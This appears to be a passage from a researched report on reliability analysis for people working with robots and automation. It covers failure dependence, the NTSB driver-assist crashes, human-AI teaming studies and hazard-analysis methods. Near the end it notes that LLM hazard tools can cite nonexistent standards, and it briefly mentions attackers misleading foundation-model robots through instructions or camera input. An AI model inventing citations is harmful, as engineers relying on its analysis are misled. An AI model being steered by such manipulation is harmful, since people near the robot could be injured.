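An engineer can often make a decision without knowing the exact probability. Sensitivity analysis means changing an estimate and checking whether the decision changes. The robot cell had an expected 0.1 joint failures a year, against a limit of 0.01. Analysts using the same method typically differ by a factor of ten, or a factor of about three above and below a middle value. If the human error probability is wrong by that much, the result lies between about 0.03 and 0.3, and the cell still fails. Analysts using different methods can differ by a factor of 100, or a factor of ten above and below. The result then lies between 0.01 and 1, and the cell just meets the limit at the lowest end.

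The engineer can also work backwards from the risk limit. The cell meets it only if people miss no more than 1 start in 1,000, the bottom of the range that Kelly and Boring give for ordinary human performance, so extra protection is sensible wherever in that range the true figure lies. The second scanner considered earlier would cut the risk tenfold whatever the human error rate. The benefit of a warning horn depends on how people respond to it, so doubt about human error is a reason to prefer the scanner even if it costs more. The scanner alone might still leave the risk above the limit.

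When several numbers are uncertain, engineers can give each one an interval. If the human figure could be wrong by a factor of ten and the robot's miss rate by a factor of three, combining the extremes gives 0.003 to 3 joint failures a year. A computer can instead draw both numbers at random from their ranges many times. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results will fall between about 0.008 and 1.3. This narrower interval assumes that the two errors are unrelated, which may be wrong if the same optimistic analyst supplied both figures.

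The limit of 0.01 falls inside both intervals, so the engineer needs to add protection or measure the human error rate, which is the less certain number. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) say in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* that project teams rarely keep track of known uncertainties, so somebody has to make sure the measurement happens. In their hypothetical example, operators at a meeting before a flight trial ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain type of flight. The managers had known since the design phase that the specification was missing, but never followed it up.

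With Bayesian updating, the engineer can revise the human error probability using new observations, as the dressing robot does with its chance of a snag. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.01 and counts as much as one miss in 100 observations. If people miss none of the next 300 starts, the estimate falls to 1/400, or 0.0025. If they miss 12, it rises to 13/400, or about 0.03. Ten new observations with no misses would lower the starting estimate only to about 0.009.

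Updating works well for events that happen often enough to be counted. But records from ordinary days contain no evidence about a situation that has never arisen, and when data are scarce, the estimate can depend mainly on the starting assumption. For tasks that no crew failed, the lower end of the NRC's range is 0.0001. That figure comes from such an assumption, because 14 successes are compatible with any lower probability of failure.

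Another option is to use a conservative bound, which is a deliberately pessimistic figure. The simplest is to assume that the person always fails. If a design meets its limit even then, it needs no human error probability. The robot cell would have 10 joint failures a year on this assumption, so its designers still need an estimate. A high figure is also not cautious in every decision. If an engineer is choosing between a human check and an automatic one, exaggerating human error favours the automatic check, which may be the worse of the two.

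These techniques are good enough for many choices between designs for familiar work, since the better design often stays better across the range of plausible numbers, but they can't certify a very low accident rate for a robot in a new setting. An interval covers doubt about the numbers in a model, but not a situation or task missing from the model. It would not have covered the ASEP team's error in the simulator, which came from leaving out the task of working out what was wrong.

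### What data would settle the dispute

The simulator studies are a good template for testing predictions about people who work with robots. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, argues that human reliability analysis needs data both to validate its models and to help analysts apply its methods consistently. In a robot study, several teams would use each method to predict error rates before anyone observed the work. Observers would then watch both beginners and experienced workers, including in some conditions where the robot's display was misleading.

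Such a test would need many more trials than the nuclear studies had. To distinguish an error probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01, researchers could watch 500 separate robot starts. They would choose the lower figure if people missed at most one start, and the higher figure otherwise. This rule would be wrong less than one time in ten, whichever figure was true. The starts would have to come from many workers, because researchers would learn little about anyone else by watching one careful person 500 times.

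To estimate perception error rates, engineers need a record of separate encounters, with the light, clothing and other conditions of each. They also need a second sensor or a human observer to establish who was there, because the robot's own log leaves out the people it missed. They could estimate the error rates at some sites and then check those estimates at other sites.

If the rates for each condition were close enough at the new sites that no design decision would change, that would be strong evidence for the reliability engineers' view. If the rates varied unpredictably even after the engineers had separated the conditions they knew about, the critics would be right that such probabilities are too unstable to calculate with. The answer could easily differ between a fenced robot cell, where conditions rarely change, and a city street.

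## Do the person and the robot fail independently?

Multiplying a robot's failure rate by a person's gives the right answer only if the two fail independently. Otherwise, the analyst needs the person's failure rate in the cases where the robot has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(robot fails) × P(person fails, given that the robot has failed)

Independence matters most for claims that a human supervisor makes a robot safe, because a supervisor can prevent harm only when the robot goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor notices 99 percent of dangerous movements in a test, but only half of the dangerous movements that the robot has misjudged. The supervisor then cuts the risk by half, rather than by the factor of 100 we would expect from the test.

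### How one failure makes the other more likely

A person and a robot may fail together because of a shared cause, such as darkness, which impairs both eyes and cameras. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes robots that work in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. The small or clouded windows obscure the view for both operators and cameras. Fog can have the same effect on a road. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driving software after crashes in which the software did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility.

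A shared cause can distort a calculation even when each party's average failure rate is correct. Take the robot cell again, where the robot misses 1 person in 1,000 and the person misses 1 robot start in 100. Suppose one entry in ten happens in poor light:

| | Poor light | Good light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot misses the person | 0.91% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Person misses the start | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

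Even if the person and the robot fail independently within each kind of light, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.0091 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.005, or about 5 in 100,000. Multiplying their average failure probabilities gives 1 in 100,000.

One failure can also cause the other. If a robot stops abruptly while it and a worker are carrying a panel, the jolt may startle the worker into letting go. Unexpected stops are dangerous on roads too, though it is often hard to establish what happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so we can't tell from these cases whether a machine's mistake led to a human one.

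A person's error can also remove the protection a machine provides. Condon describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

Finally, a reliable robot can make people less watchful, which can cancel out an improvement. If engineers improve the robot so that it misses only 1 person in 10,000, but workers relax and begin to miss 1 start in 10, the joint failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. An analyst who assumed that workers were as watchful as they had been with the old robot would expect 1 in a million.

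### Putting dependence into the calculation

THERP, the older method of human reliability analysis, has five levels of dependence between tasks. Each level has a formula for the probability that a person fails a task after failing the previous one. The formulas use *k*, the probability of failing the second task if the first has no effect on it. Analysts choose a level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

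The formulas describe two human actions, so applying them to a robot's failure followed by a person's is a borrowing. For the robot cell, with *k* at 0.01 and 10,000 entries a year, they give:

| Dependence | Formula | Person fails after the robot has failed | Both fail | Expected joint failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 entries | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 17,000 | 0.6 |
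| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 6,600 | 1.5 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.505 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Dependence also changes which improvements are worth making. If the failures are independent, the warning horn considered earlier is enough for the cell to meet its limit of 0.01 joint failures a year. With low dependence, the horn cuts the person's conditional error rate only from 0.06 to 0.051, and the cell still has about 0.5 joint failures a year.

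All five formulas are versions of

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

where *a* is the degree of dependence: 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these values have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

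Yang and Park estimated *a* from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. If *w* students fail the first task and *m* of those also fail the second, then

*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / (*w* × (1 − *k*))

For one pair of tasks, four of 12 students failed the first, and one of those four also failed the second. Yang and Park set *k* to 0.001, which makes *a* about 25 percent. The estimates for their eight example pairs range from 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate comes from only one or two joint failures, and one failure in four tries is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 80 percent. Every published pair also had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. The results give reason to doubt THERP's values but are too imprecise to replace them.

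Engineers use a similar correction for equipment. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable its backup. If two identical scanners each fail with probability *p*, both fail with probability of about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 0.001 and *β* at 10 percent, the chance that both scanners fail is about 1 in 10,000. If they failed independently, it would be 1 in a million, so shared causes account for almost all of the risk. These causes may include human errors, such as a technician misaligning one scanner and then repeating the mistake on the other.

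Suppose that a share *β* of the robot's misses comes from causes that always make the person miss too, and that the person misses a share *k* of the rest. When the robot misses, the person's error rate is then *β* + (1 − *β*) × *k*, which is THERP's formula with *β* in place of *a*. The analyst can look for these shared causes in a log of robot misses, which might show how many happened in the dark or with the view blocked for both. In its newer IDHEAS method, the NRC also moves away from fixed levels. The analyst identifies how the first failure changes the context of the next action, then recalculates that action's error probability.

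### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are poor at noticing things they seldom see. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched brief driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. A robot's supervisor has longer to look than these viewers did, but a good robot may fail much less often than once in 100 occasions.

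Even a short look away slows a person's response. Horrey and Wickens (2007) tested drivers in a simulator without automation. A hazard sometimes appeared just as the driver looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took an average of 2 seconds, and some crashed. At 75 mph, a car covers about 17 metres in that extra half second. An analyst who assumes one fixed takeover time will therefore be too optimistic about the drivers who most need to take over.

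Looking at the road doesn't guarantee that a driver will take over, either. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who detect a hazard but expect the automation to deal with it. These drivers need to know what the automation is about to do, and a camera that monitors their eyes doesn't provide that information.

Better automation seems to encourage people to do other things. The NTSB describes research by Reagan and colleagues (2025) in which drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with the same manufacturer's earlier one. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel. The survey doesn't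 show which came first, since people who like to use their phones may prefer to think the car can drive itself.

### Two crashes in which neither driver nor car braked

The NTSB's report covers two crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night while using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

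In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. A camera that monitored his gaze triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds.

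In Philadelphia, the Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit. The monitoring camera recorded her as looking ahead, but an image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. The car's sensors registered the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The software's confidence that the vehicle was a threat was too low to trigger braking, and it requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

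These crashes involved both a shared cause and reduced vigilance. A stopped car on a fast, quiet road was unexpected for the drivers and hard for the software to recognise. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect sensors of that generation to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. Darkness alone doesn't explain the drivers' failures, because another driver had just swerved around the same Honda, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could at least have started to avoid it. The NTSB attributed both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation.

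In the Philadelphia crash, speeding made both the driver and the car's safety systems less likely to prevent the collision. At 71 mph, the driver could have seen the stopped car for about 5 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph speed limit. The car's warning and braking systems would also have been more likely to help at 45 mph, which is closer to the speeds at which they had done well in tests. The NTSB listed both the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with the automation as contributing factors.

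Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes Ford's reply that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". As in Tempe, the driver and the automation could both fail without an equipment fault.

Two crashes can show how joint failures happen, but not how often one failure leads to the other. Investigators chose these cases because people had died, which leaves out the many drives in which a person or a car caught the problem. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, so she might have crashed even without automation.

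### Adding an AI system to a human check

The strongest argument for combining people and machines is that they tend to make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems that look for hazards in laboratories. A test had judged such systems unsafe because they identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour replies that such a system could still be a useful second check, since it doesn't get tired or lose concentration. If a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards, the system misses 40 percent, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent. A tired researcher who misses half would benefit more.

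This calculation assumes independence. If the two miss rates are *p* and *q*, and the correlation between the misses is *ρ*, both miss a hazard with probability

*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

A correlation of 0.3 raises the result from 8 to about 14 percent. Such a correlation could arise if both overlook hazards that are hard to see or missing from the written procedure. The other rows below use the same correlation but also let the researcher become less careful or ignore some of the system's warnings:

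| Situation | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20% |
| With AI, independent misses | 8% |
| With AI, correlation of 0.3 | 14% |
| The same, but the researcher now misses 30% | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.3, researcher still misses 20% but ignores half of the AI's valid warnings | 17% |
| Both changes together | 24% |

In the last row, the laboratory is worse off than with the researcher alone. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on people acting on the system's warnings, and that correlated errors, such as people deferring to wrong AI advice, are the most dangerous case. But his published figures don't account for either problem.

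The 8 percent is possible only if work stops whenever either party raises an alarm, including a false one. If the researcher wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe steps and the system to 20 percent, and these errors are independent, work stops at 24 percent of safe steps. Radpour treats false alarms mainly as an inconvenience, but Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that people may start to ignore automated reports if there are too many, which would undo the benefit.

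Experiments show that combinations often fall short of what multiplication promises. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, so that they could compare tasks with different scores:

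| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The AI systems usually helped people, but when the AI was better than the person at the task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

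Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent. If the people's and the AI's errors on the reviews had been independent, both would have been wrong 0.45 × 0.27 = 12 percent of the time. Someone who always knew which of them to believe could then have reached 88 percent.

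These results transfer only partly to robots. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a set of options, where a person who disagrees with the AI, for example about a review, has to decide which of them is right. Disagreement is easier to handle when a robot can safely stop, because it can do so whenever either the person or the robot detects a problem. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The results are still good evidence against assuming that a person and a robot together must be safer than the better of the two alone.

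### When one party catches the other's mistake

Machines do correct drivers' mistakes. The NTSB cites several studies in which collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduced crashes or made them less severe. With these features, the person drives and the machine intervenes when the person misses something. Systems like BlueCruise partly reverse these roles, because the person has to watch the machine. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared cars with such systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for other factors such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate for the cars with these systems. The study covered older cars from two manufacturers, so newer systems may do better, but it suggests that people and machines correct each other more reliably when the person stays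 active.

A person can also overrule a machine that has acted correctly. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo self-driving car in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. The car was right to stop and check, but its design let one wrong answer override the stop. Several other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have misled the assistant, though the report doesn't explain the answer.

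Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin argue that designers should plan for recovery instead of trying only to prevent errors. In their simplified example, the task and the attempt to recover each fail 5 percent of the time, so the final failure rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. This again assumes that the two failures are independent. If a clouded window caused the first error and also makes half of the recovery attempts fail, the final rate is 2.5 percent.

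The proposed system compares the robot's state with a description of the task, identifies departures from the goal, and reports them to the operator, who can also report errors to the system. The right response depends on the cause. A small correction may be enough if sensor noise has made an arm drift, but a failed motor needs repair. The proposal is a sketch without experimental results, but its emphasis on causes is useful because a second attempt helps most when it removes the cause of the first failure.

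### Making joint failures less likely

Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by choosing protections with different weaknesses. A pressure-sensitive mat at the entrance to a robot cell doesn't need light, so it would still work when darkness stops both the camera and the worker from seeing. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin say that adding cameras won't solve poor visibility in the glovebox. They suggest looking from another angle through a clear area and having operators measure distances when they can't see well.

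The machine's protection should also work when the person has failed. The NTSB recommends that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving, since drivers can currently switch it off, and prevent the system from speeding excessively. A US rule will require most new cars from September 2029 to brake for stationary vehicles, including at night. The cars must avoid a collision at speeds up to 62 mph and at least apply the brakes at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, its impact speed would fall to 39 mph. In the crash data it cites, this reduction lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

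Keeping people attentive is harder. Ford's monitoring system reset its timer after even a brief glance at the road, so the NTSB wants such systems to track the pattern of glances over a longer period. The NTSB also favours designs that keep people involved. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation, although the car then held its lane less precisely. A machine that performs slightly worse by itself may therefore be safer with a person. Another option is to divide a task so that each party does just the parts it does best. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had tried this with a fixed division. The average gain over the better party alone was 0.22 standard deviations, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

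For questions like the one about the school bus, the car could stay stopped until the signals end or two assistants agree that it may go. The second assistant should answer without seeing the first answer, since seeing it would make them more likely to repeat a mistake, though both might still misread the same poor image.

Engineers also need to measure the dependence that remains. In the robot cell, waiting for 100 real robot misses would take about ten years. Engineers can stage misses by having the robot start a slow, harmless movement while someone is in the cell, then recording whether the person notices. If people noticed every one of 50 staged starts, the engineers could be about 95 percent confident that the conditional error rate is below 6 percent, which would rule out THERP's low dependence level. The starts would have to be rare enough that nobody learns to expect them. Some would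 also have to happen in conditions where the robot does miss people, such as poor light, because a test in a bright, empty cell would leave out the shared causes.

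## Can an analysis find the situations that will be misread?

Engineers who stage robot errors to see whether people notice them can test only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Fault trees, hazard lists and formal models have the same limit. Hazard analysts and formal modellers think a systematic search can largely overcome this limit, because working through every command, message and state turns up situations that nobody would have thought of otherwise. Researchers in resilience engineering, and many who build robots that adapt during operation, expect the situation that matters most to be missing from the analysis anyway, so they would put more of the effort into noticing and coping with surprises.

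An analyst can use guide words to find a hazard without having heard of a similar accident. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat analysed a quarry where self-driving haulers work with loaders, an excavator and crushers. They divided the site into eight systems and used guide words to consider how messages between the machines could go wrong, for example by arriving late or going to the wrong hauler. In one entry, a hauler receives the wrong travel path and may drive into an area where people are working.

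Several accidents described earlier also support the analysts, because somebody knew about the crucial condition beforehand. Engineers knew that the Mars lander's leg sensors would give false signals, and Uber's trainers taught operators to expect people crossing between junctions. The airline and the manufacturer knew about the type of altimeter fault that contributed to the Amsterdam crash. A search that involved these people might have brought their knowledge into the design. However, the crucial knowledge is much easier to identify after an accident than before one, and a few well-investigated cases don't show how often nobody knew about the condition.

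### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof shows that a property holds in every state of a model. Suppose a model of a robot cell has two situations, "empty" and "person standing", and a checker proves that the arm never moves when the software reports a person. If the model includes a perception error table, the checker can also find cases in which the software misses a standing person. But the model has no state for a technician lying under the conveyor to reach a bolt, and the real software still has to report something when this happens. If it reports "empty", the arm moves, even though the proof about the model is still correct.

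Formal modellers can partly solve this by adding a state called "anything else", in which the software may give any report. The model then no longer guarantees that the arm never moves while a person is in the cell, because the software might report an empty cell. The engineer learns from this that safety depends on recognising people in every posture, and that a gate which cuts the power would remove this dependence. But the extra state doesn't help if the analyst has left out a whole type of harm, as happened with injury in the dressing-robot model.

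Engineers can also write down what a proof assumes. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear sites and aviation. One of the workshop's examples was a robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. Engineers use formal methods to verify a separate safety program that watches for violations and corrects them. The mission's assumptions are that the robot has a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation levels stay stable while it is inside.

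Participants wanted safety cases, the documents used to argue that a system is safe, to state such assumptions explicitly. Once engineers have written down that radiation must stay stable, they can fit a sensor that sounds an alarm when it changes, but they can't monitor an assumption that nobody noticed.

### Comparing methods on the same system

Researchers can test a search for hazards by applying several methods to the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did this with three groups of seven students who had little experience of safety analysis. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each method, the groups had two hours of training and two hours to write safety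 requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The researchers call each method's share of all requirements "recall", but the three shares add up to 100 percent. This is possible only if no two methods led to the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each method. Double counting seems more likely. If so, the figures show how much each method produced but are weak evidence of how much it missed. STPA produced about a third more than FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so the extra time could explain much of its lead.

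The share of requirement types is a better measure of breadth. It may still favour STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements partly with a scheme from Leveson, who developed STPA. The experiment produced three group results per method, so it is modest evidence that STPA prompts beginners to consider a wider range of software problems.

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes a University of Queensland project that held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants. The workshops covered self-driving haul trucks, an automated machine that cuts coal underground, and a remotely controlled coal-processing plant. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods: FMECA, STPA, HAZID (a guided discussion of hazards) and SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience).

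SAfER deals most directly with misreading. Participants list the signs that show whether an operation is safe, then consider how people might choose a response, such as by following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or delaying. They decide whether the design should encourage, tolerate or prevent each of these.

The researchers report that all four methods identified similar information. Participants rated them on five-point scales:

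| Method | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The effectiveness ratings are too close to show which method is best. The researchers had no post-workshop surveys from the haul-truck group, so there were at most 17 respondents. The methods also came in the same order each time, with HAZID first and STPA last. Participants had already discussed the same system three times before they reached STPA, which could explain why the results were so similar. SAfER produced new points about what people need to notice, although participants didn't complete the analysis in any workshop.

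Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method was enough and suggest combining parts of several. This is sensible, particularly because participants said that HAZID relies on past experience, which is scarce for a new machine. But the workshops tested the methods one at a time, so they don't show that a combination would find more.

Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, compared 15 methods without applying them to a case. The paper is about centres on shore where people monitor automated ships and sometimes steer them. They judged whether each method could cover four sources of hazard: data links, the operator's displays and controls, the operator, and functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design, such as a display that does not adequately warn the operator that its data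 are old.

Only STPA, fault trees, HAZOP and Bayesian networks (which link the probabilities of causes and effects) could cover all four categories, in some cases through published extensions. None of the six methods designed for human error covered data links or displays and controls. These judgements are preliminary, and the researchers did not assess how well each method covers a category. The comparison can reveal a gap in a safety plan, such as relying on FMEA alone for a system whose main danger is misreading, but it can't show which method would find the most important hazards.

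### Agreement between analysts and the trouble with counting

If a search were exhaustive, different analysts would produce nearly the same list. Hospitals also use FMEA, and they provide some evidence on whether analysts agree. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, a facilitator identified 34 possible failures and asked each member of a team to score them. For 17 of the failures, the scores for severity, likelihood or difficulty of detection varied by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. Changing a severity score from 3 to 9 triples the risk priority number.

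The team then met to agree on scores. They removed two failures from the facilitator's list and added four, leaving 36. A meeting can therefore improve a list, but agreement reached by discussion doesn't show that a separate team would have produced the same list.

When two teams look for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams have listed 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

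This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams have the same training and neither considers low sun, the estimate would still be 60 whether there were ten hazards involving low sun or a hundred. The method is therefore least reliable for the situations that people tend to overlook.

The number of hazards on a list is an even weaker measure of completeness. An analyst can turn "the arm moves too early" into seven hazards by listing each joint separately. A list of 200 minor deviations can omit a fatal hazard that a list of 20 includes. Completeness depends on whether the list contains the hazards that later arise.

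Researchers seldom test whether an analysis finds the situations that will be misread. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), they could compare the causes an analysis identifies with the hazards reported over a system's life, but they often compare methods with each other instead. Robot researchers could copy the design of *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), in which two hospital teams each analysed the use of two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues compared the results with observations of the work, the views of other health professionals, and the hospital's incident reports.

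A similar study of robots would need both accident reports and records of when a safeguard worked, such as each time a scanner stopped the robot for somebody entering its cell. Engineers try to remove the hazards they find, so later accidents will tend to involve the ones they missed, and accident reports alone would not be a fair test of the analysis.

### Language models as assistants

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so some engineers now use large language models to draft it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools built on these models can go wrong. The tools may cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or keep no record of which prompt produced which result.

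The researchers built an STPA tool to prevent some of these problems. For every command, the language model must either describe an unsafe control action of each of STPA's four kinds or explain why that kind doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination of command and kind, but the model also drafts the control structure that the tool takes the commands from. If the model leaves an emergency stop out of that structure, the analysis won't cover what happens when the stop comes too late.

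With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between the lists because the models used different names for the same controllers. The researchers then matched entries by shared words, but matching them by meaning raised the measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Lists from two human teams are also hard to compare, because the amount of overlap depends on what counts as the same hazard.

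Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself, and checked whether the result contained principles from a list they had derived earlier. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and all eight for running the tool safely. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A program scored these results by searching for specific wording. When the researchers used a language model as a second judge, its agreement with the program was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test shows that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show whether a model finds hazards that experienced engineers miss.

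*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people were the judges. Sixteen practitioners, including industry staff and project researchers, used the RoboULM tool to explore uncertainties in one of four systems: a mobile robot, an arm that takes laptops apart, a factory robot and a ship. In a 40-minute session, they asked a language model questions and refined its answers with ratings, examples or categories from a taxonomy.

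They rated the model's responses at 3.56 out of 5 on average, and half gave one of the top two ratings. The structured prompts scored higher, at 4.25. One complaint was that the model sometimes produced a new answer when asked to improve the old one. Sartaj and colleagues also report that language models revealed overlooked uncertainties in their earlier work, so the models can probably add useful items to a list.

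But ratings of usefulness are poor evidence of completeness, because a practitioner is unlikely to mark down a list for omitting a situation they haven't thought of either. A stricter test would give engineers and language models the original design of a robot that later had an accident, then count how many contributing conditions each identified and how many false ones they invented. The accident would have to be unpublished, because a model might have learned about a published one from its training data.

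### Robots that take open-ended instructions

An analyst can list the commands of an assembly arm, but this is much harder for a robot that uses a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data for many purposes. Such a robot might accept the instruction "tidy the kitchen" and work out the steps itself. With 20 objects and ten places to put them, there are 200 ways to place one object and 8 million sequences of three placements. Most of these sequences are harmless, and the dangerous ones may look physically ordinary.

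*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove. The movement could be slow, gentle and free of collisions, so a check on speed and force would allow it. The danger comes from what the objects are and what state they are in. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can specify or test every such case in advance. That seems right for an unrestricted household robot, but less so for one that is only allowed to move sealed boxes between two shelves.

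The robot can also misread an instruction. "Put that away" might refer to either of two objects, and the person may assume the meaning is clear. Someone may also deliberately mislead the robot through its instructions or through what its cameras see. An average error rate is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker can seek out cases where the robot fails.

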